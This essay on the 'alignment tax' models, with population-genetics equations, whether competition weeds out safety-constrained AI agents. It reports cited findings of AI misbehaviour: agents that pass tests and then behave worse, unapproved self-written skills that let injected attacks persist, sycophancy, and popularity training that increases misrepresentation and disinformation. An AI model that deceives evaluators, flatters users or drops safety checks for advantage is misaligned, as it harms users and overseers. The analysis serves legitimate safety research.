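# The alignment tax as a selection pressure against safety-constrained AI agents

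## What the alignment tax is and how a cost becomes selection

The alignment tax is the performance an AI system loses, or the extra money or time it needs, because it keeps safety constraints. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on its own with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A safety-constrained agent may refuse some requests, wait for a person's approval before it spends money, or run under a monitor that slows it down. Each of these can reduce its speed or output. The tax can also be negative, since some safety training makes a system better at its job.

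The tax matters more when many agents compete. Companies copy, buy and fund the agents that do well and drop those that do badly. If safety constraints make agents do slightly worse, constrained agents may make up a smaller share of the total each year, even if nobody decides to give up on safety. Population geneticists have had equations for this kind of process since the 1920s, and they are simple enough to apply to software. They don't show whether safety constraints carry a penalty or how large it is.

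### From a delay to a test score

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, described the idea before it had its name, in the page that is now the Alignment Forum's *aligning adds time*. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry dates that page to 22 February 2017. Yudkowsky compared two imaginary projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One takes every possible shortcut and builds a superintelligence that is unaligned, meaning that nobody has made sure it does what people want. The other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. Yudkowsky claimed that the careful project would normally need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. He compared this to rockets, which would be far cheaper if it did not matter whether they exploded. The careful project would take longer for ordinary engineering reasons. It needs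 extra parts for monitoring and longer tests, it must reject designs that nobody can inspect, and its human supervisors cannot keep up with the machine.

According to Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry, the term was first recorded two years later, in a talk that the computer scientist Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco on 29 August 2019. Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky, but was less concerned with delay than with a possible tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and an AI that is competent. He described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". As LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry summarises his view of the possible responses, companies and governments can find the will to pay the tax, or researchers can make it smaller. The same entry says that nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system if there is no tax, while at the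 maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all of its usefulness and the choice is between unaligned AI and no AI.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), at the AI company Anthropic, measured the tax experimentally in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They wrote fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate, then tested language models with and without this text placed before each task. On two tests of Python programming, the smaller models did worse with the added text, while the two largest did better. On a third test, of language, models of every size did slightly worse. The section reporting these results is headed "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", so the possibility of a negative tax has been in the literature almost from the start. The paper adds that heavier interventions than sample dialogue might still reduce performance.

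Machine-learning papers have since tended to use the term more narrowly. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024), the tax is the drop in a model's scores on other language tasks that accompanies training towards human preferences. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) applies the term to a model that handles multi-turn conversations less well after such training, and uses a logic puzzle about parking spaces as the example. This definition is sensible for a laboratory but too narrow for a question about competition, because customers also notice the price, the wait and the refusals. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI connected the tax to competition in 2022, when they wrote, in a sentence quoted by Wiktionary, that they wanted to avoid an alignment tax because it gives people an incentive to use models that are unaligned but more capable.

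### Performance, money and time

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, divided the costs of alignment into three types in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax exists when the aligned model does a task worse than the unaligned model it came from. A development tax is what the developer spends on alignment in researchers' time, computing, and payment for the people who rate answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a raw model into one aligned enough to release.

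Leike also proposed measuring lost performance as extra computing. If an aligned model scores lower than its unaligned counterpart on some task but can catch up by using more computing power per answer, the extra computing is the tax. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. Leike's other example is a model that needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks. He puts its tax at 40%, but counting only the extra answers, as in the first example, gives 30%. A percentage increase in running cost is much closer to what a customer cares about than a benchmark score.

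Daniel Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) had already made similar distinctions by comparing a system with its rivals. It called a system performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build or operate, and date-competitive if its makers can finish it no later, or not much later. These categories match Leike's taxes fairly well, except that Kokotajlo's "cost" includes running a system, whereas Leike's development tax covers only making it. Leike accounts for running costs by converting performance into computing.

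This difference matters for selection because a developer incurs a development tax once, while a performance tax affects every copy of the agent. Leike notes that most of the development tax does not grow with the size of the model. A company with millions of customers can spread it across so many of them that none notices, which a small company cannot do. Delay can act as either kind of tax. A developer that launches late once loses some customers at the start and none afterwards, but a developer that is three months late with every model is always selling an agent three months behind the best, which amounts to a performance tax.

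Kokotajlo's main point was that the kind of competition determines which form of alignment tax matters, and he sketched scenarios to show this. In one, a single AI system improves itself so fast that whoever builds it first controls the future. A rival project whose system is twice as capable at half the price loses if it needs another hundred days. In another, billions of AI agents fill the world economy over several decades, and no one person, company or machine holds most of the power. The values of the most popular designs, those with the best combination of performance and cost, then shape the future. Only this gradual scenario involves selection in the biological sense, because a race that ends with one winner has no second generation.

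A cost can also exist without selection. Leike's example is AI that does alignment research inside a company. Say this research would use computing worth 1% of the cost of developing the next model. A tax of 1,000% would raise that to 11%, which a company could afford. Since the research system has no customers to lose, the tax doesn't make it rarer. A tax becomes selection when somebody compares the two kinds of agent and acts on the difference.

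### What multiplies, and what it passes on

Here, an agent is constrained if it gives up some task performance, speed or resources to keep a safety rule, and unconstrained if it is otherwise similar but lacks the rule. Fitness is the rate at which people copy, deploy or fund a type of agent in the next period. Putting these terms into an equation also requires defining the population, which can reasonably be done in at least three ways.

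Selection applies most literally to the population of deployed agents, the copies at work at a given moment. An agent reproduces when a customer starts another copy or renews a contract. Inheritance is close to perfect because the new copy has the same internal parameters and standing instructions, including the safety rules. A generation may last a few weeks.

One can also count model families, the successive versions that a developer sells under one name. A family reproduces when its developer trains a successor, and each generation lasts months. Inheritance is looser here because it passes through training data, methods and a written policy on what the model should refuse. A safety rule can weaken or vanish between versions without anybody intending it.

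The population can also be the developers. Developers grow when investors fund them and customers pay them, and their habits spread when other companies imitate them. Imitation leads to the same mathematics as reproduction if the chance that one company copies another is proportional to the gap between their results.

One of these counts can rise while another falls. A developer with strict safety policies may attract increasing funding while its customers choose its least restricted product, so that constraints gain share among developers and lose it among agents. Anyone who claims that competition favours or punishes safety should therefore say what they are counting. Another difference from biology is that a developer can remove a constraint in an afternoon after seeing a competitor do well without it, and a law can impose one on everyone at once, whereas an animal cannot choose to drop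 a costly gene. The equations below track only the effect of unequal growth, so deliberate switching, other than the proportional imitation just described, has to be added separately.

### The odds rule

Let x be the share of agents that are constrained, a number between 0 and 1. Let s, the selection coefficient, be the proportional fitness disadvantage of constrained agents. If each unconstrained agent leaves one agent in the next generation, each constrained agent leaves 1 − s. With s = 0.05, a hundred unconstrained agents leave a hundred and a hundred constrained agents leave ninety-five. (Many biologists use the opposite sign and let s stand for an advantage.)

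The simplest way to follow the share is through the odds, the number of constrained agents divided by the number of unconstrained ones, which is x/(1 − x). In one generation the top of this fraction is multiplied by 1 − s and the bottom by 1, so

new odds = old odds × (1 − s),

and after t generations

odds after t generations = starting odds × (1 − s)^t.

Growth of the whole market doesn't affect how fast the odds fall. If demand doubles every generation, the unconstrained agents double and the constrained agents grow by a factor of 1.9, so the odds still fall by 5%. Constrained agents can become more numerous every year while their share shrinks, and a company that looks only at its own sales may not notice. *Mixed Wolbachia infections resolve rapidly during in vitro evolution* uses the same rule for two strains of a bacterium that compete inside cultured fly cells.

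For example, if constrained agents fall from 90% of the population to 10%, their odds fall from 9:1 to 1:9, a factor of 81. This takes log(81) / log(1/(1 − s)) generations, which is about 86 for s = 0.05 and about 437 for s = 0.01.

| Disadvantage s | Generations from 90% to 50% | From 90% to 10% | From 90% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 437 | 676 |
| 0.05 | 43 | 86 | 132 |
| 0.10 | 21 | 42 | 64 |

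The length of a generation in years depends on the population. If customers reconsider their agents every month, 86 generations take a little over seven years. If the unit is a model family with a new version every six months, they take 43 years, and the 437 generations at s = 0.01 take more than two centuries, by which time almost everything else about AI will have changed. This supports Kokotajlo's point, made without equations, that small gains from sacrificing what people value are a worry only under extremely intense competition. Kokotajlo added that small differences need time to outweigh luck. In the formula, more intense competition would mean a larger s for the same tax, or shorter generations.

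When s is negative, selection favors constrained agents. With s = −0.05, their odds grow by 5% each generation, and their share rises from 10% to 90% in about 90 generations. The rest of the rule stays the same, which is why much of the dispute is about whether s is positive or negative.

The replicator equation says the same thing for continuous time. A type's share grows in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the average:

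dx/dt = x × (fitness of constrained agents − average fitness).

The average is itself a mixture of the two types, weighted by x and 1 − x. Put that in, write s for the gap between the two fitnesses, and the equation becomes

dx/dt = −s × x × (1 − x).

The product x(1 − x) is small when either type is rare and largest when the two are equally common, so market share shifts slowly at both ends and fastest in the middle. With s = 0.05, constrained agents lose about half a percentage point per generation when they hold 90% of the market and about 1.3 points when they hold 50%. Starting from 90%, they would still hold 84% after ten generations. Their share would later collapse without any change in s, but an observer at that stage could easily conclude that the tax was harmless.

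The tax is a cost per agent, and s is the effect of that cost on growth, which depends on how buyers choose. A 10% tax could produce an s of zero if every buyer had to accept it, or an s well above 0.10 if all buyers switched to the slightly better product. Biologists often estimate s directly from the shares, without modelling the mechanism. *Drosophila Adaptation to Viral Infection through Defensive Symbiont Evolution* reports a coefficient of 0.263 against one group of variants of a bacterium, calculated from the slope of the log odds of variant frequencies in fly populations at generations 0, 5, 10 and 20. Anyone with a few years of good data on which agents people use could do the same calculation.

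### When s depends on the share

So far we have treated s as constant. According to *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, this is right when the types do not interact and selection does not depend on how crowded the population is. In that case, s is the difference between the rates at which each type would grow by itself. But agents in a market do interact. They trade with one another, compete for the same customers and work under rules that people write in response to what other agents did. If s changes with x, so that a type's success depends on how common it is, selection is frequency-dependent.

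On a graph of s against x, with x running from 0 to 1 on the horizontal axis, constrained agents lose share wherever the curve is above zero, so the population moves left. Wherever the curve is below zero, they gain share and the population moves right. Under constant selection the curve is a flat line, so constrained agents dwindle towards nothing if s is positive and take over if it is negative.

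Suppose instead that the curve slopes downwards, so that s is 0.05 when constrained agents are very rare, zero when they make up half the market, and −0.05 when nearly every agent is constrained. This might happen if constrained agents refused to deal with unconstrained ones, which would hurt the unconstrained agents only if many others refused too. One half is then a tipping point, so a market that starts at 60% constrained moves towards full constraint, and one that starts at 40% moves towards none. Two markets with the same technology and the same tax can therefore reach opposite outcomes because they started with different shares. A temporary push, such as a subsidy or a law that later lapses, can have a permanent effect.

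An upward slope has the opposite effect. Constrained agents gain when they are rare and lose when they are common, perhaps because only a limited group of customers will pay extra for them. The population settles where the curve crosses zero, and the two types coexist. *Negative frequency dependent selection contributes to the maintenance of a global polymorphism* describes a natural example, in which two variants of mitochondrial DNA each stay near half of the population because each does worse as it becomes more common.

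Frequency dependence also limits what we can learn from a short run of data. *Incorporating genetic selection into individual‐based models of malaria and other infectious diseases* recommends measuring the spread of a trait over 10 to 15 generations of the parasite, about two or three years, and extrapolating from there. This works only if the strength of selection stays the same as the trait becomes more common. Extrapolating from a few years of market shares for AI agents would require the same assumption, and there is less reason to think it would hold.

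The curve may also move over time. *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, a blog post on early results with human feedback, compares AI to cars. Early cars were so dangerous that making them safer was a large part of making them useful. Later safety features, such as seat belts, made the ride less pleasant, and drivers resented them. If AI follows the same course, a negative tax today is weak evidence about the tax on a more capable system, and s could change sign even if x stayed the same.

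### Three views of the curve

Three views of the alignment tax amount to different guesses about this curve. The first is that competition removes constrained agents. On this view, s is positive at every share, because somebody will always profit by dropping a constraint that others keep. The second is that the benefits of safety at least offset the tax, so s is zero or negative, because people prefer agents they can rely on and an agent that does damage is expensive to own. The third is that the sign of s depends on whom buyers, regulators, courts and other agents reward and punish.

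The disagreement is partly about how much safety training, refusals, monitoring and delay reduce an agent's performance, and how much of that loss turns into lost market share. It is also about who benefits. A constraint that stops an agent from deleting its owner's files protects the buyer, who may gladly pay for it, while a constraint that stops the agent from deceiving a stranger on the buyer's behalf protects someone outside the transaction. The rest is about whether regulation, liability or punishment by other firms and agents can push s below zero and keep it there, and whether customers differ enough for separate markets to keep both kinds of agent in business.

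## The view that competition removes constrained agents

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will favour AI agents with weak constraints. He reasoned that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He used "selfish" to describe conduct, regardless of motive. A cuckoo that lays its egg in another bird's nest spreads its own genes at the other bird's expense without intending to, and an AI agent could do something similar.

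### From Lewontin's conditions to selfish agents

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, so languages, web browsers or AI can meet them.

Hendrycks argued that AI agents will meet all three conditions. They will vary because armies, companies and households want different things from them. In his example, one company tells its agent not to break the law, and a less responsible one tells its agent not to get caught. Later agents will resemble earlier ones because developers modify existing systems or reuse their datasets and designs. Some agents will spread faster because people adopt the ones that are accurate, cheap and useful. People also keep agents that only look useful, or that would be troublesome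 to switch off.

In the replicator equation, variation keeps x strictly between 0 and 1, retention lets a safety rule pass from one generation to the next, and differential fitness means that s is not zero. These conditions don't determine the sign of s, so Hendrycks needed a further argument to show that it is positive. An agent that never breaks the law has fewer options than one that breaks it when the profit is high and the risk of discovery is low. The less constrained agent may rarely use its extra options, but it gains when it does and loses nothing the rest of the time. This argument is persuasive, but it assumes that the less constrained agent judges its risks well and that customers don't avoid it because it would cheat.

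Animals sometimes help others at a cost to themselves, so Hendrycks also asked whether AI agents might evolve to help people. Animals help those who can return the favour, but humans will have little to offer an AI that outperforms them at everything. Animals also help relatives because they share many genes, but an AI has far more in common with other AIs than with people. Groups of cooperators can outcompete groups of cheats, but a group of AIs benefits from including humans only if the humans contribute something. Very intelligent agents might also reason their way to morality. That would protect people only if moral truths exist, reason can discover them, they are good for humans, and the agents act on them. Hendrycks did not rule this out, but thought it foolish to bet on all these conditions being met.

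Most of these points concern AI far more capable than people. The argument about options does not assume this, so it is more directly relevant to the alignment tax. It could apply to an agent that negotiates contracts or places advertisements today.

Developers will try to select for good behaviour, but Hendrycks gave reasons to expect only partial success. Training rewards what testers can see, so an intelligent agent could behave well until its release, much as Volkswagen installed software that cut its cars' emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. Competition also limits how cautious decision-makers can be. In Hendrycks's example, a country at war is certain to lose unless it gives its AI systems more autonomy, and its leaders might rationally do so despite a 10% risk of losing control of them.

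His historical evidence is a sequence of AI systems. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, was stronger and could also learn other games, but its decisions were much harder to follow. Large language models then gained abilities that their developers had neither planned nor foreseen. Developers did trade transparency for performance at each step. However, Deep Blue and AlphaZero differ in almost every respect, so comparing them provides little evidence of how much a safety rule would reduce the performance of an otherwise similar agent.

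### An economy of machines that copy themselves

*Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, criticized Hendrycks for arguing in words when biology and economics offer many formal models. The economists Ely and Szentes built such a model in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) to find out whether market prices could keep self-promoting AI in check.

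The imaginary economy contains machines, a fixed supply of electricity, and a consumption good for people. Machines turn electricity into output. Each machine's software is a single number, h, which sets how many new machines it makes before turning the rest of its output into goods for people. A machine with h = 1 makes one replacement for itself, and a machine with h = 1.2 makes 1.2 machines. Every new machine carries a copy of its maker's software. Firms decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can always shut a machine off, but they cannot rewrite its software.

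The best value for people is h = 1, because the economy needs one new machine for each old one, and building more reduces consumption. Suppose a copying error produces a few machines with h slightly above 1. Whether these mutants spread depends on what buyers can see.

If buyers understand the software perfectly, the market can stop the error from spreading. Each type of machine has its own price, and the price of self-promoting machines can fall to zero. A firm that owns one then has no reason to give it enough electricity to make surplus copies, because nobody will pay for them. But if every type happens to sell at the same price, self-promoting machines spread even though buyers can tell the types apart.

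If buyers cannot see the software at all, every machine sells for the same price and receives the same electricity. Mutants therefore leave more descendants than ordinary machines. The only stable outcome is an economy in which machines make only more machines, and are so numerous that each gets just enough electricity to build one replacement. People consume nothing, and no new mutant can do better, since all output already goes into copying.

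The main result is about the case in between, where buyers observe how many machines each machine has made, with a random error of at most a in either direction. An ordinary machine makes one, so any reading up to 1 + a could come from an ordinary machine, and the market treats it that way. A mutant gives itself away only when its reading exceeds 1 + a. Even if buyers destroy all of its offspring whenever that happens, its growth factor per generation is

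h × G(1 + a − h),

where G(z) is the probability that the error is no greater than z. When h is barely above 1, the gain from extra copies rises in proportion to the excess, while the risk of exposure rises much more slowly, because errors close to the maximum are rare. Some mutant can therefore always outgrow the ordinary machines, however small a is. Ely and Szentes proved that with anything short of perfect transparency, zero human consumption is the only stable equilibrium.

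The theorem does not give a rate for this, but a numerical example suggests that it could be very slow. Suppose the measurement error is at most a tenth of a machine and follows a triangular distribution, with small errors more likely than large ones. A mutant with h = 1.01 then has a 0.5% chance of exposure and grows by a factor of 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, per generation. If measurement becomes ten times as precise, the most successful mutant has h = 1.0001 and gains only 0.005% per generation. If these advantages stayed constant, ordinary machines would take about 890 generations to fall from 90% of the population to 10% in the first case, and about 88,000 in the second. In this model, better monitoring can greatly slow the mutants' spread, but it does not make the good outcome stable. The proof covers only the start of an invasion, when mutants are too few to affect prices, not the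 path from there to collapse.

Hendrycks and the two economists describe different routes to the same result. In Hendrycks's account, companies choose loosely constrained agents because those agents perform better. In the economic model, no firm profits from a self-promoting machine, which spreads only because buyers can't reliably tell it apart from other machines. A comparable AI agent might tilt its advice slightly towards its developer's products. Customers would notice a large bias and leave, but might never detect a small one.

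### Safe agents in an unsafe population

Hidden differences between agents also matter for safety testing. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveys the risks of agents that update their own memory, tools or code without a person approving each step. It claims that a population of such agents can drift towards unsafe behaviour even if every agent meets its safety requirements. It calls this "Simpson's paradox of safety", after the statistical effect in which a trend in every group vanishes or reverses when the groups are combined.

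Competition could increase harm even if every agent passes the same safety test. Suppose the test allows harmful actions in up to 2% of tasks. One type of agent causes harm in 0.1% of tasks and another in 1.9%, so both pass. If the second type is faster and its share of tasks grows from 10% to 90%, the average rate of harm rises from 0.28% to 1.72%, about six times as much, although no agent has changed. The average could exceed 2% only if agents behaved worse together than they do alone, perhaps because each relies on another to carry out a check.

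Lin and colleagues argue that safety checks take time and block some successful actions, so selection removes the checks unless the measure of fitness explicitly includes safety. They also calculate that losing 1% of safety compliance per generation adds up to a 40% loss after 50 generations. The arithmetic is right, but the 1% is an assumption. In their experiments, they tried 40 attacks on two open-source agent systems and recorded whether the malicious content persisted. Populations of agents never competed, so the experiments do not test whether selection removes safety checks. A direct test would need many agents interacting over many rounds, as in the simulated market for language models and the farming simulation discussed later.

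### What the conclusion needs

Constrained agents disappear only if four premises hold together. First, the alignment tax must be positive and matter enough to buyers to make the constrained agents' disadvantage, s, positive whatever their share. Second, the tax must compound, with the same disadvantage returning in each generation. Third, nobody can be offsetting it, whether by paying extra for safe agents, fining unsafe ones or refusing to deal with them. Fourth, variation must keep arising, because if every agent is constrained, their share, x, stays at 1 until somebody builds one without the rule.

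Hendrycks's case for compounding relies on speed. He expects AI systems eventually to modify their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. At a hundred generations an hour, a selection coefficient (s) of 0.01 would reduce constrained agents from 90% to 10% of the population in under five hours. The same change would take more than two centuries for model families that developers renew every six months. But selection can go no faster than people or automated processes can compare results, and a customer may need weeks to tell which of two agents works better, however quickly the agents can copy themselves.

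Hendrycks contrasted his own scenario with an optimistic one in which a single careful laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it at a price reasonable enough to discourage others from developing their own. Selection would then lack the variation it needs, because there would be no agents with fewer constraints for competition to favour. Hendrycks considered this scenario highly improbable.

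### Breeders and their customers

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that natural selection in Lewontin's minimal sense will act on AI. But they argue that Hendrycks's prediction of selfishness depends on a narrower idea, blind selection, in which no intelligent being chooses who reproduces. Their main example is dogs, which also meet Lewontin's conditions, though many breeds are gentle and obedient. Breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding, so aggression lowers a dog's fitness. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. They point out that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild, and that people still decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw.

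They also doubt that deception would defeat the breeders through Darwinian selection, because AI systems would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against the change. Ely and Szentes give one reason to think this is possible, which is that small deviations are the hardest to detect. But one of the central assumptions of their model is that machines inherit software directly from other machines. Domestication removes that assumption if the developer makes every copy from one master file, because an error in one deployed agent is then not passed on to others.

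The obvious reply to the breeding analogy is that breeders compete for customers. Hendrycks made this point in an appendix before Boudry and Friederich wrote. People who select AI systems are trying to stay competitive, so they often choose what helps them win in the short term over what they would ideally prefer. If one developer selects for safety, another can select for performance and take its customers. Developers' foresight therefore does little to favor safety if they expect caution to put them out of business.

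Boudry and Friederich take this view seriously and respond with the examples of aviation and nuclear power, which both became safer over decades despite economic competition. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. But they explain such cases by saying that consumers wanted safety, regulators demanded it and courts made carelessness expensive. This shows that people can offset the alignment tax, but not that foresight alone is enough. Boudry and Friederich also don't claim that domesticated AI must be safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

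Products already differ in how much control people have over what agents inherit. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, a system called Hermes wrote new skills for itself after conversations and saved them as executable code without asking anyone. All 40 attacks persisted this way. OpenClaw, a comparable system, held proposed skills until the user approved them, and it blocked all 40. Lin and colleagues counted an attack as blocked once it was waiting for approval, so the result doesn't measure how many a hurried user would accept. Both systems are popular, and users who value convenience may prefer the one that doesn't ask. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing power.

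Of the four premises, continuing variation is the best supported, because many developers and users can modify AI systems and domestication does not make them all want the same thing. Compounding holds only in a weaker form, because designs pass from one model to the next but a developer can also restore a constraint that an earlier version lost. Whether the tax is positive remains open. The argument about options gives a reason to expect a positive tax but does not measure it, and the economic model concerns self-copying rather than any disadvantage from safety rules. Aviation shows that the fourth premise, that nobody offsets the tax, is not true in general. It is most plausible for small lapses that harm strangers, because the buyer has little reason to look for them and monitoring can easily miss them.

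## The view that safety pays for itself

The argument that competition removes constrained agents assumes that the alignment tax is positive. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, disputed this assumption in September 2024. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that some safety techniques make a system more capable, so developers will adopt them out of self-interest even if they care nothing about safety. In the best case AE Studio could imagine, a technique would remove the risk of catastrophe and improve performance so much that nobody could compete without it.

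Some writers use the term "alignment windfall" for an investment that a company expects to help with alignment and also to raise its profits within three to twelve months. Startups constantly look for cheap ways to improve their products, so they should adopt a windfall quickly once they know about it. Often they don't know about it, because they rarely plan more than a month or two ahead and a company that finds a windfall has a reason to keep it secret. Researchers could therefore make AI safer by finding windfalls and publishing them.

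### How the examples have held up

The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. AE Studio argued that RLHF makes a model less toxic and much better at tasks and conversation, and that all the leading developers adopted it for this reason. AE Studio quoted a 2022 Anthropic paper in which RLHF improved the capabilities of large models, while models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) lost some capability. Askell and colleagues had seen a similar pattern a year earlier with sample dialogues.

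The claim about usefulness has held up better than the claim about safety. Training on people's preferences rewards what people like, including flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Some used a version that tended to endorse what they had done, and others used one that did not. Those who used the flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported three experiments with 2,405 people. They also found that eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

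Another of AE Studio's examples was process supervision, in which a developer rewards each step of a model's reasoning as well as the final answer. AE Studio credited this method for the safety of o1, OpenAI's newly released reasoning model, which scored four times better on a hard test of resistance to misuse. The example was weak because OpenAI had not disclosed whether it trained o1 this way. AE Studio also hoped to build AI systems that treat other people's interests as part of their own goals and cooperate better as a result, but this was a research proposal with no measured gain in capability.

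More recent work has brought the tax close to zero but not below it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic text to the data a model first learns from, which requires no new algorithm. This improved alignment and only marginally affected general capabilities, an effect the researchers hoped to correct with minor changes. They expect developers to adopt safety techniques more readily when the techniques are simple and reduce performance only slightly.

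AE Studio's later essay, *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, lists ten papers as further support, but some of them make a weaker point than the argument needs. One describes a way to train models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour together. It beats other methods of doing this, but that doesn't show that it beats training for helpfulness alone. Another paper, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, recommends averaging a model's parameters from before and after RLHF, and its title suggests that RLHF does impose a tax.

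### More capable, cheaper or easier to sell

People who say that safety pays for itself may mean that a safety technique makes a model more capable, that it does so with fewer resources than other techniques, or that customers prefer the safer product. These claims need different evidence.

The evidence for the capability claim is good. GPT-4 after RLHF is far more useful than its base model, which had learned only to continue text.

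A commenter under AE Studio's post pointed out that whether the technique is cheaper depends on what else the developer could have done with the money. Suppose a developer can raise a model's score by three points with safety training, or by five points by spending the same sum on more computing. The safety training improves the model but still carries a tax of two points. AE Studio replied that some alignment techniques might be the most cost-effective way to gain certain capabilities. That is plausible for RLHF, which Leike estimated at 5–20% of the total cost of an early instruction-following version of GPT-3.

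The claim about sales is true in some cases. Nathan Labenz, a volunteer who tested an early GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained only to be helpful, called it "totally amoral". The model suggested targeted assassination as a way to slow AI progress. A company that sold such a product would risk trouble, and OpenAI gave GPT-4 more safety training before releasing it. Elicit, an AI research assistant, breaks research tasks into small steps that people can check. Its customers stake their reputations on the results, so they have good reason to pay for reliability.

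Flattery is a harder case because people prefer the flattering version, even though it gives them worse advice. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author of the experiments, observed that users know models flatter them (Stanford University, 2026). A warning may therefore do little to change what they choose.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models directly for popularity. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts, simulated audiences chose between pairs of messages, and the models were trained on the winners. In nine of ten combinations of model and harmful behaviour, the behaviour became more common. After one kind of training, a Llama model's sales pitches won about 56% of contests against those of the original model, and the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. Real people also preferred the trained model's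 pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons. A Qwen model's social media posts won 57.5% of their contests, while the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%.

So training for popularity can make a model less honest even if nobody intends it. The experiment provides weaker evidence that dishonesty itself increases sales or popularity. After the same kind of training, the Qwen model misrepresented products 40% more often but gained almost no sales, and the Llama model's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. To measure how honesty affects sales, El and Zou would have needed to train another model equally hard for sales while penalising false claims.

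### Competition between biased providers

Customers might also get good service from providers that don't share their goals. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a user who can choose among several biased AI systems does nearly as well as with one that fully shares her goals.

Their example is a doctor who consults AI systems about treatments. Each system belongs to a drug company that wants patients to recover but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug. Every company first fixes how its system will converse, much as a developer does when it releases a model. In the simplest version, the doctor evaluates all the systems and uses only the one that leads her to the best decisions on average. Each company cares what she prescribes, even if she uses another company's system.

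Let u(a, y) be how good action a is for the user when the facts are y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be how good it is for provider i, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The main assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' utilities, plus a constant c, stays within ε of the user's utility:

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε for every a and y,

where the weights w are not negative and add up to 1. No single provider has to be close to the user. If two drug companies have equal and opposite biases, the biases cancel in the average and ε is zero.

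Collina and colleagues proved that in every Nash equilibrium, where no provider can do better by changing only its own system, the user's expected utility is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned provider would give her. If she were doing worse than that, any provider could switch to the system that a perfectly aligned provider would offer, and she would choose it. In equilibrium no provider gains from this switch, so the weighted average of their utilities doesn't rise. But that average, apart from the constant, is within ε of her own utility both before and after the switch. She could therefore gain at most 2ε, which contradicts the assumption that she was more than 2ε behind.

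The guarantee weakens when providers share a bias. Suppose every provider gains an extra 0.1 if the user buys a subscription she doesn't need, and otherwise shares her preferences. No choice of weights removes this bias. The smallest possible ε is 0.05, so under the theorem she could end up as much as 0.1 worse off.

To test the assumption, Collina and colleagues simulated 100 providers by rewording the instructions to one language model. On film ratings, the best weighted mix had more than 70% less error than the best single provider, measured against average human ratings. A simple average did worse than the best single provider. The biases can therefore cancel, but only with the right weights. These simulated providers had no commercial interests to bias them all in the same direction. The theorem also assumes that users can tell which system serves them best, but the experiments on flattery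 suggest that people often can't.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to many users with different goals. A similar guarantee holds if each provider can tailor its system to each user. If all users get the same system, as with a model that anyone can download, competition can fail completely. Suppose one provider would like to inform Ann but cares more about keeping Ben ignorant, while its competitor would like to inform Ben but cares more about keeping Ann ignorant. Neither provider can inform one user without informing both, so in one equilibrium both providers reveal nothing and both users do badly.

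These guarantees cover users but not bystanders. The benchmark is a system fully aligned with the user, which would help her deceive a customer if she profited from it. When the theorem's conditions hold, competition guarantees her nearly that much help. A refusal that lowers her utility by more than 2ε can persist only if the conditions fail, for example because all the providers dislike the deception. In the mathematics, that shared dislike counts as a shared bias, which makes ε larger.

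The model also has a fixed set of providers, and none grows by attracting users. It therefore shows that a user can get good service from biased providers, but it does not show whether constrained agents gain market share.

### Dials and shared techniques

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued that advanced AI systems will inevitably have settings that trade safety against capability. Developers can test a system for longer, make it wait for people to understand and approve its plans, or deny it money and unrestricted internet access. They can also make it more careful to follow laws and social customs. Each makes the system safer but limits what it can do or how fast. Byrnes expected some ambitious, competitive or desperate people to choose the less safe settings.

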